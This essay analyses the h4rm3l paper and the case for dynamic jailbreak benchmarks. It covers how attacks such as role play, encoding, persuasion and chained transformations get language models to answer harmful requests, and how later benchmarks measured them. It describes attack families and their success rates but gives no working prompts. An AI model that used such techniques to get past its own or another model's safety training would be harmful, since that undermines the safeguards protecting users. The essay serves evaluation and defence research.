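# Moussa Doumbouya's case for dynamic rather than static safety benchmarks for language models

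## What the authors argue against fixed jailbreak tests

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak attack changes a prompt to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker can wrap the request in a role-play story, translate it into a language with few speakers online, or encode its letters. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) count an attack as successful if the model refuses a prompt P but responds to a modified prompt P′ with a reply that is on topic for P, regardless of the reply's quality.

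Researchers measure resistance to such attacks with a jailbreak benchmark. It has a list of harmful requests, one or more attacks to apply to them, and a judge, meaning the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful. The usual result is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful requests that the judge rules the model answered harmfully under a given attack. If an attack draws harmful answers to 30 requests out of 50, its ASR on that model is 60%. Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *h4rm3l*, write this as

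ASR(p) = E[ H( LM( p(x) ) ) ]

Here x is a harmful request, p is the attack, LM is the model under test (the target model), and H is the judge, which returns 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. E is the average over requests.

An ASR therefore depends on the attack, the model, the set of requests and the judge, and changing the judge alone can change it substantially. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared six automatic judges with human labels on 300 prompts and replies. Agreement ranged from 56% for a simple string-matching rule to about 91% for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, with a suitable prompt.

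Moussa Doumbouya is a PhD candidate in computer science at Stanford University, advised by Christopher Manning and Dan Jurafsky. His public case against fixed tests consists of the h4rm3l paper, written with seven co-authors, and its project page. His CV lists no later safety paper and no talk on h4rm3l. The h4rm3l system, short for "harm elicitation language", generates new attacks for each model tested.

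### The argument step by step

Doumbouya and colleagues make their case in a few lines of their introduction. Set out in steps, it goes:

1. The stock of known attacks keeps growing.
2. A variation on a known attack can work as a new attack.
3. A combination of known attacks can do so too.
4. A fixed list of requests and attack prompts therefore misses much of what an attacker could try, and is not enough to assess a model's safety.

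The number of known attacks keeps growing. The authors point to attacks that rely on encoding, translation and persuasion, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still reports that "new attacks continue to appear", which it treats as a reason to build detectors that work on unseen attacks. Wei and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. The other, which they call mismatched generalization, is that models learn to read from an enormous and varied body of text while safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs, so models can understand many forms of input that they have never learned to refuse. More capable models can have more of these gaps. GPT-4 could follow requests in an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read, so an attack that failed on the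 weaker model worked on the stronger one. A list that keeps only the attacks that work on today's models will therefore tend to leave out attacks that would work on the next ones.

To support its point about variations, the introduction cites only one study, of jailbreak prompts circulating online. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They attacked models with strings of characters that a search algorithm had optimised. When some requests still failed on GPT-3.5, one author spent up to 30 seconds on each, rewording the human-readable part, and got nearly all of them through. This was one person testing one model, but it suggests that a small change can turn a failed attack into a successful one.

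The case for combining jailbreaks comes from Wei and colleagues, who tested 30 methods (including a control that left the prompt unchanged) on 32 harmful requests and labelled the replies by hand. Against GPT-4, two kinds of instruction about the reply's form succeeded on 22% and 25% of requests, and a text encoding succeeded on 34%. All three together succeeded on 56%, and a longer combination on 94%. Against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the same three methods succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests alone and 66% together.

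Combining attacks often makes them stronger, but less often on models that cannot follow the complicated input. The combinations did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently for this reason. On Claude, the longest combination did slightly worse than a shorter one (81% against 84%). When Zou and colleagues joined three of their optimised strings into one, the ASR rose from 47.4% to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but fell from 29.1% to 24.2% on GPT-4.

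The coverage argument requires only that some combinations of attacks work and that nobody can tell which without trying them. Doumbouya and colleagues gave h4rm3l 22 attacks from the literature as starting examples. Counting order and allowing repeats, these form 22³, or 10,648, chains of three, even before anyone varies the settings within each attack. Most of those chains may well be useless, but a short list will still miss the effective ones except by luck. The idea persists in later work such as *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), which starts from the hypothesis that attacks a model resists one at a time can get through together.

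Leaving one attack out of a test can make a model look almost invulnerable, as results from Chao and colleagues show. They tried four attacks on Llama-2, an open Meta model with a reputation for refusing. A role-play template popular online and an attack in which one model rewrites prompts for another both had a success rate of 0%. An optimised string of characters had a success rate of 3%, while a hand-tuned template combined with random search reached 90%.

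Training against particular attacks also makes models look safer than they are. Every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on Claude v1.3 failed, and they found signs that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of their other attacks succeeded. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model against one optimisation-based attack. That attack's ASR was 5.9% on the trained model, compared with about 30% on the Llama 2 chat models, but the training helped less against attacks that looked different from the one it used.

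The conclusion therefore holds only in a limited form. A high attack success rate on a fixed list proves a weakness, but a low one proves only that those attacks failed. The same limit applies to any finite test, including h4rm3l, whose search through combinations tries more of the space than a list does but still leaves most of it untried. The premises also don't show that a fixed list ranks models in the wrong order, a separate question that matters more to many users. In the abstract of *h4rm3l*, as presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2025) go further and blame poor coverage for "the widespread deployment of unsafe LLMs". Their experiments don't support that causal claim, because they test models and attacks, not companies' decisions to release.

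### Coverage, saturation and staleness

Critics of static benchmarks, which test every model with the same prompts or attacks and are never updated, tend to conflate three complaints that need different remedies.

A coverage gap is the set of possible attacks that a test never tries. It exists from the day the test is published, and a wider search would fix it. A test is saturated when scores bunch so close to one end of the scale that it no longer separates models. A jailbreak test can saturate at the bottom, when every model refuses everything, or at the top, when every model gives in. Harder or easier items would fix this. A test is stale when it no longer predicts resistance to current attacks as well as it did, because models or attacks have changed since it was written. Only adding new material later will help.

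Doumbouya and colleagues mainly object that fixed jailbreak tests have limited coverage. They also note that the set of known attacks keeps expanding, so a list that was complete last year would be incomplete now, but they do not base their case on tests expiring as developers patch their models. Others make that broader argument, including Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) in *The Scales of Justitia*, a survey of safety evaluation. They give three reasons for moving to dynamic evaluation: developers fix the weaknesses that known prompts exposed, so newer models look "seemingly safe" on old tests; test data leaks into safety training data; and attackers keep changing their methods. In an early sign of the patching problem, a role-play template worked on 75% of requests when Wei and colleagues tried it against GPT-4 in 2023, but on none when Chao and colleagues tested a later version. Chao and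 colleagues thought OpenAI had probably patched it.

Saturation was the original motive for dynamic benchmarks, which produce new items over time, for each model, or both. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) noted in *Dynabench* that GLUE, a well-known set of language tasks, had saturated within a year. They built a platform where people write examples in repeated rounds to fool the current best models, and other people check that the examples are valid.

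Evidence for the survey's complaint does little to support a claim about coverage, and vice versa. The survey's complaint would be supported by proof that an old attack no longer works on new models. A claim about coverage would be supported by an untried combination that breaks a model on the day a benchmark is released.

### How static the earlier tests were

The h4rm3l paper describes four predecessors, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, as using "static or templated sets of illicit requests and adversarial prompts". This description fits some of them better than others.

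AdvBench is the test set that Zou and colleagues wrote for their own attack in 2023. It contains 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce word for word and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. The requests are fixed, but the set contains no attacks, so users must supply their own. Zou and colleagues expected that they might have to adjust it as developers changed what they prohibited.

HarmBench, from February 2024, has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 110 involve images. Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models and defences against 18 attacks, which are methods, many of them automated, rather than a list of prompts. The attack method generates test cases for each behaviour, the target model replies, and a classifier scores the replies. Some methods run a new search against each target, while others reuse prompts from people or from other models. Mazeika and colleagues found that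 every attack did poorly on at least one model and every model did poorly against at least one attack, which directly supports the case for breadth in h4rm3l. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes HarmBench as going "beyond static evaluation" for its links to automated attack and to training.

JailbreakBench followed in April 2024 with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, which were included to catch models that refuse too much. Chao and colleagues call its collection of attacks an "evolving repository". Anyone may submit new attacks, and the team planned periodic updates and allowed for replacing the judge. They also fault two earlier benchmarks for testing only "static templates". Four months later, the h4rm3l paper made much the same complaint about them.

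Automated red-teaming, in which software attacks a system to find its faults, could produce new attacks for each target well before h4rm3l. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to generate test questions for another and a classifier to score the answers. PAIR (2023) uses a model to propose an attack and revise it based on the target's reply. LLM-Fuzzer starts from human-written templates and mutates them.

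| Test or method | Harmful requests | Attacks | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by Perez and others (2022) | Generated | Generated together with the requests | Trained classifier |
| AdvBench (2023) | Fixed | None supplied | Exact match for strings; for instructions, human judgment where needed |
| PAIR and LLM-Fuzzer | Supplied by the user | Generated for the target model | A model, fixed during a run |
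| HarmBench (2024) | Fixed | Fixed set of methods, many of which generate new prompts | Fixed |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | Fixed | Repository open to submissions | Fixed, but open to replacement |
| h4rm3l (2024) | Fixed, from AdvBench | Generated for each target model | Fixed |

The label "static" is still partly accurate. JailbreakBench's repository grows only as fast as people submit to it, and the paper that introduced it had artifacts from four sources. Archived prompts do not change, and Chao and colleagues archive them to give researchers a stable basis for comparison. HarmBench does not generate new methods or chain the ones it has.

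The difference between h4rm3l and benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench is better described as composition, the ability to combine attacks, than as dynamism. Doumbouya and colleagues explain this difference more carefully in their related work section than in their introduction. They credit HarmBench with a wide variety of attacks and a well-defined pipeline, and describe their own contribution as a formal language for combining attacks and generating new ones. They say JailbreakBench's attacks are not meant to be combined.

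Only the attacks vary in h4rm3l. The requests come from AdvBench, and the judge is GPT-4 with a set prompt. In the 2024 abstract, Doumbouya and colleagues promised to move beyond "static datasets and taxonomies of attacks and harms", but the harms remained fixed. This is a limitation because AdvBench is not a demanding list. One HarmBench author searched Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests and found them for half, compared with none for HarmBench's own context-dependent requests. The sample is tiny, but a test can still generate endless new attacks for requests that a search engine could answer.

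The published comparison of six models is also a fixed test. It applies 83 attacks to 50 AdvBench requests. The attacks are the 22 from the literature, 60 that h4rm3l generated, and a control that leaves the prompt unchanged. Someone who downloads that set and runs it on a new model is using a static benchmark, though a more varied one than usual. The test is dynamic only when someone runs h4rm3l's synthesizer, which proposes and scores new combinations, against the new model.

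The authors may have shared some of these concerns. The paper's subtitle in 2024 was "A Dynamic Benchmark of Composable Jailbreak Attacks for LLM Safety Assessment". For ICLR 2025, they changed it to "A Language for Composable Jailbreak Attack Synthesis". The new abstract used neither "dynamic" nor "static", and in it they criticized existing tests for covering too few attacks that were too similar to each other. They gave no public reason for the change, and they kept the introduction's claim to offer a dynamic safety benchmark.

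## How h4rm3l makes a new test for each model, and what its experiments found

h4rm3l's claim to offer a dynamic benchmark rests on its synthesizer, which uses the attacks that work on a target model as examples for writing new ones. Its library of primitives, its search and its judge all affect the attack success rate (ASR) it reports.

### The library, the search and the judge

A primitive is a basic text transformation: a function that takes a prompt and returns an altered prompt. The library covers the broad types of attack that earlier researchers had described, such as encoding, translation, persuasive rewording, role play and fixed templates. Most primitives have adjustable settings, and they can be chained, so an attack made of n primitives is

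p(x) = Dₙ( … D₂( D₁(x) ) … )

where x is the harmful request and each D is a primitive with its settings. Two of the primitives are generic. One adds any text before or after the prompt, and the other runs any piece of code on it. Because of these, Doumbouya and colleagues can say that their language includes every attack that works by changing the text of a prompt. But being able to write an attack down is a long way from finding it. What h4rm3l covers in practice depends on the search, which repeats four steps:

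1. The synthesizer picks 15 attacks from a pool of examples, which at the start holds 22 attacks.
2. An auxiliary language model sees those 15 and writes 20 new ones.
3. The synthesizer applies each valid new attack to five requests from AdvBench and sends the results to the target model, and the judge scores the replies.
4. Every new attack that scores above the pool's average joins the pool.

The score in step 3 is an estimate of the ASR. In the ICLR version of the formula, the judge's verdict is H( x, LM( p(x) ) ). It depends on the original request x as well as the reply, because the judge has to decide whether the reply answers x.

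Step 1 involves a trade-off. If the synthesizer always picks its highest-scoring examples, it exploits what it knows and gets more attacks of a kind that already works. If it picks widely, it explores. It wastes more tries that way, but it may come across a different kind of attack that works better. The authors' preferred method shifts gradually from exploring to exploiting. In round t, an example with measured ASR s gets a selection weight drawn at random from a Beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1:

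weight ~ Beta( λts, λt(1 − s) )

The average weight is s and its variance is s(1 − s)/(λt + 1), where the constant λ sets how fast the variance shrinks as t grows. For an example with an ASR of 60%, the weight has a standard deviation of 0.20 when λt is 5 and 0.05 when λt is 95. A mediocre example therefore often gets a high weight by chance early on, but rarely does later.

Doumbouya and colleagues compared this method with two others. One picks examples uniformly at random. The other rates each example by the scores of the new attacks it helped generate, not by its own score.

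GPT-4 judges whether each reply is a refusal, a harmful answer to the request, or unclear. Only harmful answers count towards the attack success rate. Because many attacks encode the text, GPT-4 also receives a description of the attack so that it can decode the reply.

### Six models and 83 conditions

In 2024 the authors ran the search against two models each from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o), Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet) and Meta (Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B). They report 15,891 new attacks, including 2,656 with an estimated ASR of at least 40%. The 83-condition benchmark includes 60 of these attacks, the ten that scored highest in the search on each model. The authors ran every condition on all six models.

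The paper describes the 22 starting attacks as state of the art. Its appendix labels 17 as previously published and five as the authors' own. This distinction matters when checking how much h4rm3l improved on earlier work. The table lists the authors' stated margins next to the scores in their appendix.

| Target model | Highest ASR | Best of 17 published attacks | Best of 5 attacks by the authors | Stated margin (points) | Margin over all 22 (points) |
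|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 30% | 68% | 50 | 26 |
| Llama-3-70B | 90% | 58% | 26% | 32 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 84% | 84% | 10 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82% | 40% | 8% | 42 | 42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74% | 24% | 28% | 46 | 46 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 44% | 2% | 2% | 42 | 42 |

Four margins match the appendix if the comparison includes the authors' own starting attacks. The GPT-3.5 margin should be 4 points, not 10. The GPT-4o margin should be 64 points over the published attacks or 26 over all 22 attacks, not 50. The synthesizer hardly helped on GPT-3.5. The ten attacks it found while searching on that model reached 80% at most, less than an optimised string of characters from 2023.

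In this experiment, the search for new attacks changed the estimated level of risk a great deal but the ranking of models only a little, compared with the full fixed list of 22 attacks. The full list ranks the models almost as the new attacks do. With the new attacks, GPT-3.5 moves from first to third, and the three most vulnerable models end up within six points of each other. Judged by the 17 published attacks alone, GPT-4o looks far safer than GPT-3.5 (30% against 84%), while with the new attacks it looks no safer. But one attack that the authors wrote by hand had already raised GPT-4o to 68%.

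The comparison favours the new attacks in two ways. The synthesizer optimised them on the models under test, whereas the authors ran the 22 starting attacks unchanged. There were also 60 new attacks and only 22 old ones, and the best of a larger group tends to score higher by luck alone. The 83 conditions include no attacks from other methods that adapt to their target, such as PAIR or LLM-Fuzzer, so the margins don't show that h4rm3l searches better than those methods.

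### Why the authors want each model to have its own attacks

The best argument in the h4rm3l paper for testing each model with its own attacks is that attacks often fail to transfer. The table below shows the mean ASR for each group of ten attacks, calculated from the scores in the appendix. Rows show the model used in the search, and columns show the model tested.

| Search model | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Sonnet |
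|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 46% | 40% | 5% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 69% | 10% | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 20% | 71% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49% | 65% | 34% | 54% | 16% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52% | 67% | 20% | 19% | 60% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 74% | 72% | 1% | 11% | 46% | 28% |

On five of the six models, the attacks from that model's own search had the highest mean ASR. On Llama-3-70B, the attacks from its own search averaged 71%, while those from Claude 3 Sonnet's search averaged about 1%. Someone who tested Llama-3-70B only with the Claude 3 Sonnet attacks might conclude that it was nearly immune. The attacks that worked on Llama-3-70B also almost never worked on Llama-3-8B, even though the two models are from the same family.

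Differences in the models' abilities are probably part of the reason. On their project page, Doumbouya and colleagues note that some primitives, including one for encoding, succeeded more often on the larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. This fits Wei and colleagues' earlier finding that an encoding can get past a model's training only if the model can read it. It would also explain why the attacks from Llama-3-70B did so well on GPT-4o and so badly on its smaller sibling.

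The h4rm3l paper also says that attacks from any model generally transfer well to GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. That overstates the transfer, which averaged 29% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and 20% from Llama-3-70B to GPT-3.5.

The case for targeting is weaker when judged by the worst attack, which most users of a safety test care about more than the average one. The highest ASRs on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet all came from attacks that the synthesizer had found on a different model. For each model, a tester who used only the 50 attacks found on the other five would still reach 94% on GPT-4o, 88% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet. The highest ASR would fall to 82% on Llama-3-70B, 64% on Claude 3 Haiku and 54% on Llama-3-8B, still well above what the 22 starting attacks achieved.

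Much of h4rm3l's gain came from having a wider range of attacks, which a fixed list could also have supplied. Searching for attacks on the target model itself added 8 to 20 points on three models and nothing on the others. These results support the complaint about static benchmarks' coverage more strongly than the claim that every model needs a new test.

### Five requests per candidate

The search tests each candidate on only five requests. The authors chose this number for speed and acknowledge that it makes the estimates worse. An attack with a true ASR of 60% has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of getting five harmful replies out of five, so about 78 of every 1,000 such candidates would get a perfect score by luck. The search produced over 1,700 candidates per model on average and sent only ten of them to the benchmark, so lucky candidates could easily take the place of better ones.

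Lucky scores also influence the rest of the search, because the synthesizer scores each candidate once and never retests it. Under the weighting formula, an example with a measured ASR of 100% has no spread, so it gets the maximum weight in every later round, even if it scored that high by chance.

On Llama-3-8B, for example, the top 20 attacks had a mean attack success rate above 80% by the end of the search. When the authors retested the top ten on 50 requests, the mean was 54%, and one attack succeeded only 34% of the time.

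The same problem affects two of the paper's headline claims. An attack needed only two harmful replies out of five to count among the 2,656 successes, and an attack with a true ASR of 20% would reach that threshold about a quarter of the time. The introduction also says that several attacks exceeded 90% on proprietary models "such as Anthropic's Claude-3-Sonnet", but with five requests, only a perfect score exceeds 90%. In the main benchmark, no attack exceeded 44% on that model. Anthropic had added safety filters to the researchers' account by then, so nobody can tell how much of the drop was due to luck.

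Retesting on 50 requests helps a lot, but the standard error is still about 7 points when the ASR is near 50%. Picking the highest of many scores also adds an upward bias. If ten attacks all had a true ASR of 80% and their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 89%. Several of the gaps in the benchmark, including the 4 points on GPT-3.5, are too small to mean much.

Sampling error can't explain everything, though. *Automated Redteaming with h4rm3l, a Language of Jailbreak Attacks* (2024), an early version of the paper, also has an experiment on defences, in which the authors ran some of the starting attacks on GPT-3.5 with no defence in place. One encoding attack that scored 2% against GPT-3.5 in the paper's benchmark scored 58% in this experiment. The optimised string that scored 84% in the benchmark scored 94%, higher than anything h4rm3l produced against GPT-3.5.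 A different version of the model or the judge might explain these differences.

### How much of the novelty came from people

To test how much the library mattered, the authors ran the search on GPT-4o with only the two generic primitives. They rewrote the starting examples in generic form, so the examples contained the same ideas but none of the library's ready-made parts. After 80 rounds, the top 20 attacks still had a mean ASR below 70%. With the full library, the mean passed 80% by round 10.

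The gap was wider in the retest on 50 requests. According to the scores in *Automated Redteaming with h4rm3l, a Language of Jailbreak Attacks*, the ten best attacks made from generic primitives succeeded on 16% to 42% of requests, with an average of 26%. With the full library, the average was 80%.

The method of choosing examples mattered much less. Picking them at random gave ten attacks that averaged 70%, and one reached 94%, equal to the highest score on GPT-4o in the main benchmark. The random version still added only above-average attacks to the pool, which may be why it did so well. On these figures, balancing exploration and exploitation added about 10 points, and the human-made library added more than 50.

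Doumbouya and colleagues report that the most successful attacks were new settings and combinations of human-designed primitives. The synthesizer wrote some encodings that were not in the library, but the researchers think it probably modelled them on an encoding in the starting examples. Even the names of the primitives affected performance, because the auxiliary model used them as hints.

This limits how long h4rm3l can stay current by itself. It can indefinitely recombine known kinds of attack to test new models, but when attackers invent a new kind, somebody will probably have to add a primitive for it.

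The authors also report that attacks built from more primitives generally had higher ASRs, which they take as support for the idea that combining attacks makes them stronger. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the search builds on its earlier successful attacks, so later attacks could be both longer and better without the length being the cause. They also observe that attacks with similar code often had very different ASRs. That may be true, but scores based on five requests would vary widely even if the attacks were identical.

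### What the judge counted as harmful

For the final version, the authors compared the judge's verdicts with human labels. Up to seven annotators labelled each of 122 replies drawn from all six models, and the authors treated the consensus as correct. The judge's accuracy was 78%. People agreed with 72% of its verdicts that a reply was harmful (its precision), and it identified 76% of the replies that people considered harmful (its recall). Individual annotators matched the consensus 93% of the time.

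The judge had done better in an earlier check. Two authors labelled 100 replies from Claude 3 Haiku and dropped the seven on which they disagreed. On the other 93, the judge had 88% precision and 100% recall. The later figures are more reliable, because this sample came from a single model, contained only 22 harmful replies and left out the hardest cases.

False alarms and misses partly cancel out when an ASR is moderate, but not when it is very high, because the judge has then marked almost every reply harmful and can have missed very few. The best score on GPT-4o was 94%, or 47 harmful verdicts out of 50. If people would confirm 72% of those verdicts, about 34 would remain, and the ASR would be closer to 70%. The real precision for that attack could be higher or lower, but there is some reason to suspect it is lower, because a search that maximises harmful verdicts will favour attacks whose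 replies the judge wrongly marks as harmful.

A reply could also be labelled harmful without giving useful help, because the authors' rules counted any sign of willingness to comply. In one example they labelled harmful, the model enthusiastically agreed to a request for malicious software but supplied no code.

### What the authors released

A Stanford database now stores Doumbouya and colleagues' results as a fixed grid of six models, 113 attacks and 50 requests. The extra 30 attacks match the number retested in the comparison of search methods. The database drops unclear replies, whereas the paper counts them as failed attacks, so the same replies can produce different ASRs. If a model gives 20 harmful replies, 20 refusals and 10 unclear ones, its ASR is 40% by the paper's rule and 50% by the database's.

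Researchers need the synthesizer to test a newer model as the authors recommend. At first, in *Automated Redteaming with h4rm3l, a Language of Jailbreak Attacks*, the authors promised to release the benchmark and the code to replicate the experiments, but offered the synthesizer only "upon reasonable request" because of the risk of misuse. Anyone without access to it had, in practice, a static benchmark. The ICLR version lists software for synthesizing attacks among its open-source contributions, and in its ethics statement the authors urge people to use it only for defence. This made the dynamic test available to outside researchers, but also let attackers run the same search.

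## What later tests show about ageing attacks

In the h4rm3l study, a system changed while researchers were still testing it. Before Doumbouya and colleagues could run their benchmark on Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic noticed that the experiments kept producing harmful content and added safety filters to the researchers' account. Some attacks had already scored 100% on a handful of requests during the search. With the filters in place, the highest attack success rate was 82% on Haiku and 44% on Sonnet.

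The models' names and version dates stayed the same, so a record of which model the researchers tested would not have revealed the change. The test also provoked the change, because at five requests per candidate the search sent each model more than 8,000 attack prompts on average, which a developer can notice.

The fall in scores doesn't isolate the effect of the filters, though. Doumbouya's team had no unfiltered account on which to run the same benchmark, and some of the earlier perfect scores were probably luck, since each candidate was tested on only five requests. The search's top attacks had averaged above 80% on both Sonnet and Llama-3-8B. On retesting, the best ten averaged 28% on Sonnet and 54% on Llama-3-8B, where the team reports no new filters. The filters may explain Sonnet's larger drop, but its candidates may also have been luckier in the search. The team warns that its Claude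 results are not comparable with the others.

### Old attacks on newer models

A cleaner test of ageing would keep the attacks, requests and judge fixed and change only the model. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did roughly this with 11 published attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply fully answered the original question, and found that attacks succeeded less often on newer models.

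Old attacks might also fail in later studies because researchers copy them badly. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks from the papers that introduced them, then ran each in its original setting. The average ASR was 0.26 points above the published figure. Individual attacks differed from their published figures by 5.7 points on average, and only those that fell more than ten points short got a second round of repairs, which raises the average ASR a little. Still, most old attacks seem to work about as well as first reported on the models they were originally tested against, so when one fails on a newer model, the model is probably the reason.

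*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on h4rm3l's own transformations. Franco tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the reply as harmful. This rule is much stricter than relying on a single judge.

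| Attack | Use of the target's replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over rewritten prompts (TAP) | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR), partial runs | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording (PAP) | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Six fixed h4rm3l transformations | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

For the last row, Franco reports 46,956 attempts per model, which is exactly six transformations times 7,826 requests. Each attempt therefore used a single transformation, without chaining or search, so the row does not measure the h4rm3l system.

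The row does support the claim that fixed attacks become less effective over time. Encodings, ciphers and stock role-play templates, which were standard in jailbreak tests in 2023 and 2024, now almost never work on these two models. A short test built from them would also be saturated. Applying the six transformations to 50 requests, the number used in the h4rm3l benchmark, would give 300 attempts, with about 0.5 expected successes on Opus 4.8 and 0.1 on Fable 5, so both models would most likely score zero.

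It is harder to say how much less effective the attacks have become, because Franco tested no older model. In 2024, the best previously published attack scored only 2% on Claude 3 Sonnet with the extra filters, so its score could hardly fall further. On Claude 3 Haiku it scored 40%.

The comparison with adaptive attacks is also uneven. PAIR could try 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams, and the study counted these up to 96 prompts as one attempt. The six transformations had one prompt each and counted as six attempts. Together, the six broke at most 80 of the 7,826 requests on Opus 4.8 (1.0%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.2%), the totals if every success fell on a different request. On that basis, tree search did at least eight times as well as the transformations on Opus 4.8, rather than 50 times, and at least 23 times as well on Fable 5, rather than about 140. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues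 (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, even reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts.

PAP, the persuasion method, succeeded far more often than the fixed transformations. A bigger budget can't explain this, because PAP makes one attempt per request and gets no feedback. The method dates from 2024, and h4rm3l's library includes a version of it, but it isn't one of Franco's six transformations. The near-zero row therefore covers only part of the library and leaves out a persuasion method that still works.

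Persuasion also shows that an old attack can become more effective again. Its ASR rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. Franco had switched to a different attacker model by then, which may account for some of the rise, and is confident only about the direction of the change. A stronger attacker should have helped tree search too, but its ASR rose much less, from 5.02% to 8.75%. A tester who had dropped persuasion after seeing the Fable 5 result would have missed the weakness in Fable 5.1. This is a good reason to repeat old attacks on each new model as well as search for new ones.

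Nobody appears to have published a rerun of h4rm3l's full synthesizer on a 2025 or 2026 model, so it is unclear whether its search would still find effective chains. The Stanford database of Doumbouya and colleagues' results still covers only the original six models. Cost may be one reason, since *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking, gives h4rm3l's main limitation as costly repeated synthesis that produces attacks specific to one target. A rerun would matter because the case for h4rm3l rests on combining methods, and nobody has shown whether methods that now succeed once in 600 attempts can still strengthen one another, as Wei and colleagues' methods did on GPT-4.

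### Known attacks, kept secret

Old jailbreak attacks have lost more of their effectiveness on some models than on others. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, released its first complete jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The team sent each model 264 harmful requests, first as written and then reworked using existing jailbreak attacks, and reported results for 11 attacks.

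Their main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

NVR, the non-violating response rate, is the share of replies that do not break MLCommons' safety standard. A positive gap means the model behaved worse under attack. Across all eight models, NVR fell from 88.92% to 81.35% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points.

Almost all of that came from small models. The three with 31 billion parameters or fewer had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies with the attack than without it.

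This could be real resistance. A model may learn to recognise what jailbreaks look like and refuse any prompt that resembles one, even if the request is harmless. But the model may also have misunderstood the altered prompt, or the judge may have misunderstood the reply. Maple and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. The attacks may also have suited other models better. The team chose each attack's settings by testing them on Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B, which are older or smaller than the large models in the benchmark. If attacks transfer as poorly as they did in the h4rm3l experiments, a low score on a large model might mean only that nobody had searched for attacks on that model.

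Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap a request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text each had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the baseline. The low rate for encodings fits Franco's results, but the high rate for role play does not. Stock role-play templates had almost no effect on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while similar attacks remain among the most effective on these open-weight models, so an attack that no longer works on one developer's models can still work on another's.

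Known attacks also revealed weaknesses that plain requests did not. For violent crimes, only 1.56% of replies to plain requests (three of 192) were unsafe, compared with 16.67% under attack. For indiscriminate weapons, the rate rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. A benchmark of plain requests would have been nearly saturated on violent crimes, and adding old attacks was enough to fix that.

The judge's errors make all these rates uncertain. In a check against human labels, it flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Those error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because a model that always answered safely would then be rated unsafe 37.9% of the time, twice the rate observed under attack. The replies in the check were probably harder to judge than most. This leaves no sound way to correct the published rates. If the judge wrongly flags more safe replies when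 a prompt has been altered, its errors also account for part of the gap.

The benchmark also does not show that models have improved. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version, from October 2025, and has since fallen to 7.57, but MLCommons changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between the two versions. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall as progress.

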